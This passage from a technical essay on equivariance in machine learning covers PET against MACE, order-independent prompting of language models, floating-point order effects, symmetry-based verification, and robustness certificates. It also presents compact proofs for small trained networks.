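One experiment compared PET with an equivariant network called MACE, using matched numbers of parameters. The target was part of the electronic Hamiltonian of gold, which has components up to degree 6. Each model was trained on a single structure of 64 atoms and tested on 99 others. PET generalised at every degree, except for the smallest version with a shared output network. MACE generalised only for components whose degree did not exceed that of its internal features, and for higher degrees it often did no better than predicting zero.

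The atoms in this metal have almost octahedral surroundings, in which low-degree features nearly cancel, much as the vectors from an atom to four neighbours arranged in a square cancel. MACE therefore failed because its features stopped at too low a degree, not because it was equivariant. But high degrees require a lot of computation, so equivariant designs often leave them out. The smallest PET was 1.7 times as fast as the MACE model of the same size that included high enough degrees.

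Abbott and colleagues also averaged predictions over rotations and reflections to measure separately the error of the averaged prediction and the violation of symmetry. Both generally fell as PET grew from 2.8 to 64.9 million parameters. The violation was a minor part of the error for dipoles and magnetic shieldings, but for the degree 3 and 4 components of the electron density it remained at least half as large as the error of the averaged prediction. Because the squares of the two parts add up, removing a violation exactly half as large as the other part lowers the root-mean-square error by only 11%.

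Infrared and Raman spectra, which reveal how a molecule vibrates, provided a direct test. PET predicted the spectra of most of the 7,184 molecules well. Where it failed, Abbott and colleagues averaged its predictions over 24 orientations, but this appreciably improved the results for only one molecule. The failed predictions depended strongly on orientation, but their averages were also wrong, probably because similar molecules were rare in the training data.

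Averaging k independently trained networks made the violation of symmetry fall as 1/√k, the same rate as averaging one network over k random rotations. Unlike rotation averaging, averaging networks can also reduce the error of F̄, but it requires training k networks instead of one.

The largest PET reached accuracy similar to that of NequIP-L, a published equivariant model of electron density, on the same targets, but only after fine-tuning with a better loss. NequIP-L remained more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of molecule, while PET fitted 14 times as many atoms into the memory of one processor. Abbott and colleagues did not match the models' training compute, so the comparison is weak evidence about scaling.

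### What would reconcile the results

Equivariance may substitute for data, in which case augmentation would provide the same benefit given enough training. The limited-data results of Brehmer and colleagues and the competitive performance of unconstrained models support this view. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh argue instead that equivariant models make better use of each additional unit of compute.

The results conflict partly because the experiments hold different things fixed. Augmentation closed the gap when the network trained on a small dataset thousands of times. It cannot provide new molecules or scenes, and it adds little when every example is new. Brehmer and colleagues also found an advantage for equivariance in that case, but it was a roughly constant factor, not a better scaling exponent.

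The projection identity helps show where the disagreement about exponents comes from. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also averaged the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations at test time. This reduced the loss by a constant factor, with quickly diminishing returns, but did not change the exponent. Averaging removes the symmetry violation r, so r cannot explain the network's poor exponent, which must come mainly from slower learning of the symmetric function F̄. GemNet-OC and eSEN may have better exponents because their geometric features are better, or because deep equivariant networks are easier to train.

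Separating these causes would require training the same transformer with and without the constraint, with the same geometric inputs and separately tuned settings, over several orders of magnitude of compute. Islam and colleagues come close with the tied and untied heads described earlier, but they compare them at only one budget per task. The study would also have to report GPU-hours as well as operations, and the errors from F̄ and r separately. If only r differs between the two versions, augmentation or a little averaging should suffice at scale. A better exponent for F̄ would mean that the constraint helps the network learn the physics.

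For force fields, test error may also be the wrong measure. Ananth and Yue (2026) prove in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials* that a potential can have tiny energy and force errors and still lead a simulation to almost entirely wrong configurations. Under some assumptions, this can happen even when the potential has all the right symmetries. These are worst cases, but a fair comparison should include long simulations as well as predictions for single structures.

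## What equivariance gains for verification

Verification means proving that a network has some property for every input in a given set, whereas test error covers only the inputs tested, even over long simulations. Equivariance can make a property hold for any weights, so that property needs no checking. It can also shorten a proof, because a result for one input carries over to its rotated or reordered copies. If a trained network is only approximately equivariant, its weights can still be used to calculate an upper limit on how far it departs from the symmetry.

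### Language models that ignore the order of options

The order of some parts of a prompt, such as the options in a multiple-choice question or two texts to compare, should not affect a model's answer, but in practice it has a large effect. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four language models as judges, each on 1,200 pairs. When the models had to pick a winner, swapping the two candidates reversed the verdict for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model.

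McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, removed this dependence with a method called Set-Based Prompting, which changes two things inside the model:

- All options start from the same position number. If a question takes up positions 1 to 6 and the options have two and three tokens, they occupy positions 7 to 8 and 7 to 9, and the text after them starts at 10.
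- A mask stops the tokens of one option from attending to the other options.

Reordering the options then leaves every token's position number unchanged, and each token can still attend to the same tokens. The earlier argument for attention without position information therefore applies to these reorderings, so every layer is equivariant to them. The model computes its answer from tokens after the options, so the answer is invariant. This holds for any weights, so the method works on a trained model without retraining.

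The drawback is that the model was not trained on such prompts. On the CommonsenseQA dataset, accuracy stayed within the unmodified model's range under two orderings, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MMLU, McIlroy-Young and colleagues ran some of the models on all 24 orderings of the four options. The order-independent accuracy of the Llama 2 models fell within or above the middle half of the 24 results, but for Llama 3 it was as low as the worst ordering. Numbering the options improved accuracy, but the numbers impose an order, so the guarantee no longer holds.

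Fine-tuning can recover the lost accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on MMLU questions in the new format, with a loss function that rewards a gap between the right answer and the best wrong one. Order-independent accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which was not in the training data, rose above the original model's accuracy when credited with the better of two orderings for each question. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 12.66 to 12.76. Fine-tuning with the usual cross-entropy loss lowered accuracy.

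*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) uses similar positions and a similar mask, but also lets the prompt's tokens attend in both directions. The question's tokens can then gather information from all the options in one layer and pass it to each option in the next, so the options can influence each other indirectly while the model remains invariant to their order. The table compares the accuracy of an ordinary and a modified Gemma 2B, both fine-tuned on each dataset. In the "every order" column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in all the orderings tested.

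| Dataset | Ordinary, average over orders | Ordinary, right in every order | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 83.98% | 77.31% | 85.80% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.32% | 26.88% | 65.02% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.89% | 68.47% | 80.18% |
| SIQA | 74.33% | 63.97% | 76.15% |

Taking a majority vote over every ordering of the options also makes an ordinary model invariant, but this takes 24 runs for four options and 120 for five. Set-LLM, with a single run, did better than the vote in 16 of 20 combinations of model and dataset.

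Some designs go further and isolate the candidates completely. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *One Pass, Any Order*, rank films and books for a user by scoring each candidate from the user's history and the candidate's own text. The model can no longer compare candidates, which may explain a small loss in quality. On film ratings with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ranking quality (nDCG@10, at most 1) was 0.817, compared with 0.849 for the same fine-tuning without the constraint. Agreement between rankings from different input orders (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.886 to 0.988.

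### Rounding and sorting

In exact arithmetic that agreement would be 1. Bito and colleagues do not explain the gap, but rounding is a likely cause, because it makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in deep learning, stores only eight significant binary digits, so it has no number between 256 and 258. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

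Such differences are tiny but accumulate over the layers. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models in bfloat16 but had to evaluate them in 32-bit precision, which is slower, and then observed no inconsistencies. Higher precision makes a changed answer less likely but does not rule it out. The proofs of invariance assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, so they do not cover a program that runs in floating point.

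*DeciForm* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by fixing the order of the computation. The model isolates candidates, sorts them by the bytes of their text before processing, adds numbers in a fixed order and breaks ties by content. Reordering the candidates never changed the model's choice.

But sorting alone is enough to stop the order of the candidates from affecting the choice. Tian and colleagues also trained a model that sorts the candidates and then reads them all together, and reordering them never changed its choices. Without sorting, 13.38% of choices changed under at least one reordering. With a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on tasks with several candidates was 77.38% for isolation, 76.72% for sorting and 76.50% for neither. These differences are small, and each figure comes from a single training run. Isolation took slightly longer, at 95.8 milliseconds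 per request compared with 93.9 for sorting.

Sorting is therefore the way to guarantee order independence that takes the least work when the options are known in advance. The program around the model should do the sorting, since *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that an attention-only transformer with a causal mask cannot learn to undo a given permutation. But a model given sorted options can still favour certain positions, so changing the first letter of one option may move it up the list and alter the answer, even if the meaning stays the same.

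The order of rows and columns in a table often carries no meaning. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examined pretrained networks that make predictions from tables and found that most of them can be made invariant to reordering rows, columns and class labels without retraining or losing benchmark accuracy.

### Checking one input from each orbit

Order independence follows from the architecture, but most properties of interest also depend on the weights. A specification defines which outputs are acceptable for each input, for example those in which no predicted force exceeds some limit. Suppose that whenever Y is acceptable for X, gY is acceptable for gX, for every group element g. If an equivariant network f meets the specification at X, it also meets it at gX, because its output there is gf(X). A verifier therefore has to check only one input from each orbit.

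For eight distinct tokens, one check covers 8! = 40,320 orderings. If each token can take 64 values, there are about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ sequences but only 1.06 × 10¹⁰ unordered collections. Checking one ordering of each collection therefore reduces the number of checks by a factor of about 26,000. This is less than 40,320 because a sequence with repeated tokens has fewer distinct orderings.

Rotation equivariance reduces the number of dimensions a verifier must check. Eight points in three-dimensional space have 24 coordinates. We can rotate them until the first point lies on the first axis, which makes two of its coordinates zero. We can then rotate about that axis until the second point lies in the plane of the first two axes, which makes one more coordinate zero. This leaves 21 coordinates. If a verifier divides the range of each coordinate into ten intervals, the number of boxes to check falls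 from 10²⁴ to 10²¹. Numbering the points by their distance from the origin before rotating them also uses the permutation symmetry and lowers the count to about 2.5 × 10¹⁶. That is still far too many to check one by one, so an efficient verifier is still necessary.

Equivariance reduces the work of verification only to the extent that the specification and the set of inputs share the network's symmetry. With eight tokens, a limit on the output for token 1 alone is symmetric only under reorderings of the other seven, so one check covers 5,040 orderings. If the specification has no symmetry, equivariance doesn't reduce the work. Many verifiers consider only small changes to one particular input. Reordering distinct tokens usually moves that input out of the region being checked, in which case the region contains no duplicates to skip.

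Failures also carry over to the whole orbit. Set-LLM gets about 35% of the ARC-Challenge questions wrong, and it gets the same questions wrong in every order. *Rotation Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly warns that averaging a judge's verdicts over several orders reduces disagreement but does not certify that the verdicts are accurate or fair.

Little published work verifies transformers by checking representatives. The idea is better established in control engineering. *SceneChecker* (2020) uses symmetry to simplify the verification of moving vehicles. Its method requires a symmetric controller, but in one example the neural controller of a quadrotor drone did not respect horizontal rotations. The paper fixed this by rotating the drone's state to a reference orientation, applying the network and rotating the resulting command back, which makes any controller symmetric under these rotations.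 *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) proves that if an action meets certain safety constraints in one state, the transformed action meets them throughout that state's orbit, provided that the physics and the constraints have the symmetry. *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking* (2023) applies a related idea to optimisation over graph neural networks, adding constraints that can stop a solver from examining the same graph under different numberings.

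### Robustness certificates for whole orbits

A robustness certificate guarantees that a prediction stays the same when the input changes by less than some distance r. Randomised smoothing can provide one by adding random noise to the input many times and returning the most common prediction. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network predicts the winning class with probability p, then r = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.2 and p = 0.9, r is 0.256.

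Even a slight rotation can move an input further than that. Schuchardt and Günnemann (2022) used handwritten digits represented as sets of points, whose coordinates have an average norm of 10.67, in *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates*. Rotating such a digit by 2 degrees moves it by 0.37. When they combined this rotation with small random changes, the ordinary certificate with σ = 0.1 covered almost no digits.

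If the classifier is invariant to rotation, the certificate also covers every rotated copy of every input within distance r. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that smoothing with normally distributed noise of equal variance in every direction preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings, so the smoothed classifier can use this larger guarantee. With it, the number of guaranteed predictions in the experiment hardly changed with the rotation angle. They also derived the strongest certificate possible from the prediction probabilities and the invariance alone. This certificate is identical to the simpler one for translations and stronger in theory for rotations, though it certified no additional examples in the rotation experiment.

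Predictions such as forces should rotate with the input, so a certificate must allow for that rotation. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) therefore compares f(X) with g⁻¹f(gX′), where X′ is a slightly changed input and g is any symmetry. For an equivariant network, g⁻¹f(gX′) = f(X′), so an ordinary certificate for small changes covers all the transformed inputs without extra computation. The certificate also does not require finding how close two inputs are under the best symmetry, which is NP-hard for graphs whose nodes can be renumbered, for example.

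Schuchardt and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts the forces in small molecules. For changes of up to 2 femtometres in the atoms' positions, the guaranteed limit on the change in force was on average 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's test error. However, 2 femtometres is only 0.00002 Å, and bonded atoms are around 1 Å apart. The certificate therefore covers every orientation of the molecule but only minute changes in its shape. It also requires knowing the task's symmetries, since full rotation invariance would again be wrong for telling a 6 from a 9.

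### Shorter proofs about small trained networks

A proof can also use structure that a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one attention head to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, can be tested, but the aim was to prove a lower bound on accuracy with less computation than that. The table gives averages over 151 trained networks.

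| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof relies on three properties of the head: its attention increases with the size of a number, its attention hardly depends on position, and it copies the numbers it attends to. The proof therefore checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers (the largest, the last and one other) and assumes the worst possible order.

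The networks used learned position vectors, so their symmetry was only approximate. Removing the effect of position on attention barely changed the average accuracy, from 99.92% to 99.93%. Exact symmetry alone would have reduced the 16.8 million inputs only to about 2.9 million, because the network's output comes from the last token and only the other three can be reordered. The cubic proof cut the number of operations by a factor of about four million, mostly by using other features of the head.

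The follow-up by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, relies more on symmetry. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no attention to compose two members x and y of S₅, the group of 120 reorderings of five items. The networks gave each possible answer z a score that depended almost entirely on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. If this dependence were exact, the correct answer would have the same lead over the others for all 14,400 inputs, so checking one input would be enough. The proof constructs an idealised network with this exact symmetry and bounds the difference between its scores and those of the trained network. The trained network is certain to be correct on any input where this bound is too small to overturn the idealised network's lead.

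The proof ran three times as fast as testing every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The speed-up is far less than 14,400-fold because bounding the difference also takes computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a way to judge explanations of a network, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight guarantee from a short proof.

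These methods may not scale to large models. Gross and colleagues found that each network component without a known structure adds an error, and that a proof must assume these errors combine in the worst way. The guarantee can then be useless even when the actual errors are small.

### Bounding the asymmetry from the weights

For attention, one can bound the departure from rotational symmetry without testing any inputs. Suppose M = aI + E, where the operator norm of E, the most by which it can stretch a vector, is at most δ. Let every token have length at most B. Rotating two tokens x and y by Q changes their score by

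(Qx)ᵀM(Qy) − xᵀMy = (Qx)ᵀE(Qy) − xᵀEy,

because the contributions of aI cancel. Each term on the right has size at most δB², so the score changes by at most 2δB². In the softmax, the numerator and the denominator each change by a factor of at most exp(2δB²). No attention weight can therefore rise or fall by a factor of more than exp(4δB²).

For example, let M = diag(1.1, 0.9, 1.0), a = 1 and B = 1. Then δ = 0.1, scores change by at most 0.2, and attention weights change by a factor of at most e^0.4 = 1.49. The tokens (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) come close to this bound. The first token's attention weight on the second is 0.100, and rotating both tokens onto the second axis raises it to 0.142, a factor of 1.42.

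The OV matrix adds a similar term. If R = bI + F and the operator norm of F is at most η, the head's output for a rotated input differs from its rotated original output by at most

‖R‖B(exp(4δB²) − 1) + 2ηB.

With R = I, the limit in the example is 0.49, whereas the actual difference for the two tokens is 0.084.

These limits hold for every rotation and every token of length at most B, whereas testing random rotations can miss the worst one. The limits are useful only if δB² is small. RMSNorm without learned scales gives a token of width 768 a squared length of 768, so δ would have to be at most 0.00003 to keep attention weights from rising by more than 10%.

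The limited rank of small heads also weakens the bound. If the head dimension is less than D, M sends some nonzero vector v to zero, so E sends v to −av and δ is at least |a|. The bound is then at best exp(4|a|B²), which barely constrains a head that attends selectively.

The calculation is more promising for tokens made of small vectors, because any matrix that commutes with the group can replace aI. For three-dimensional vectors, such a matrix has the form A ⊗ I₃, and a reasonable choice for each entry of A is the average of the diagonal of the corresponding 3 × 3 block of M. The largest singular value of M − A ⊗ I₃ is then δ.

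Conversely, it would be useful to infer from a small equivariance error that the weights are close to exactly equivariant ones. If the weights are bounded and the error is small for all inputs in a ball, a compactness argument shows that the weights must approach equivariant ones as the error goes to zero. The rate of convergence is an open question, and without an explicit rate the result gives no numerical bound on how far the weights are from equivariant ones for a given error.

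A small error on typical inputs does not guarantee that M is close to the identity. The earlier head with random 64 × 768 query and key matrices computes nearly rotation-invariant scores for most pairs of tokens, but its M is at a distance of at least 1 from the identity because it maps 704 independent directions to zero.
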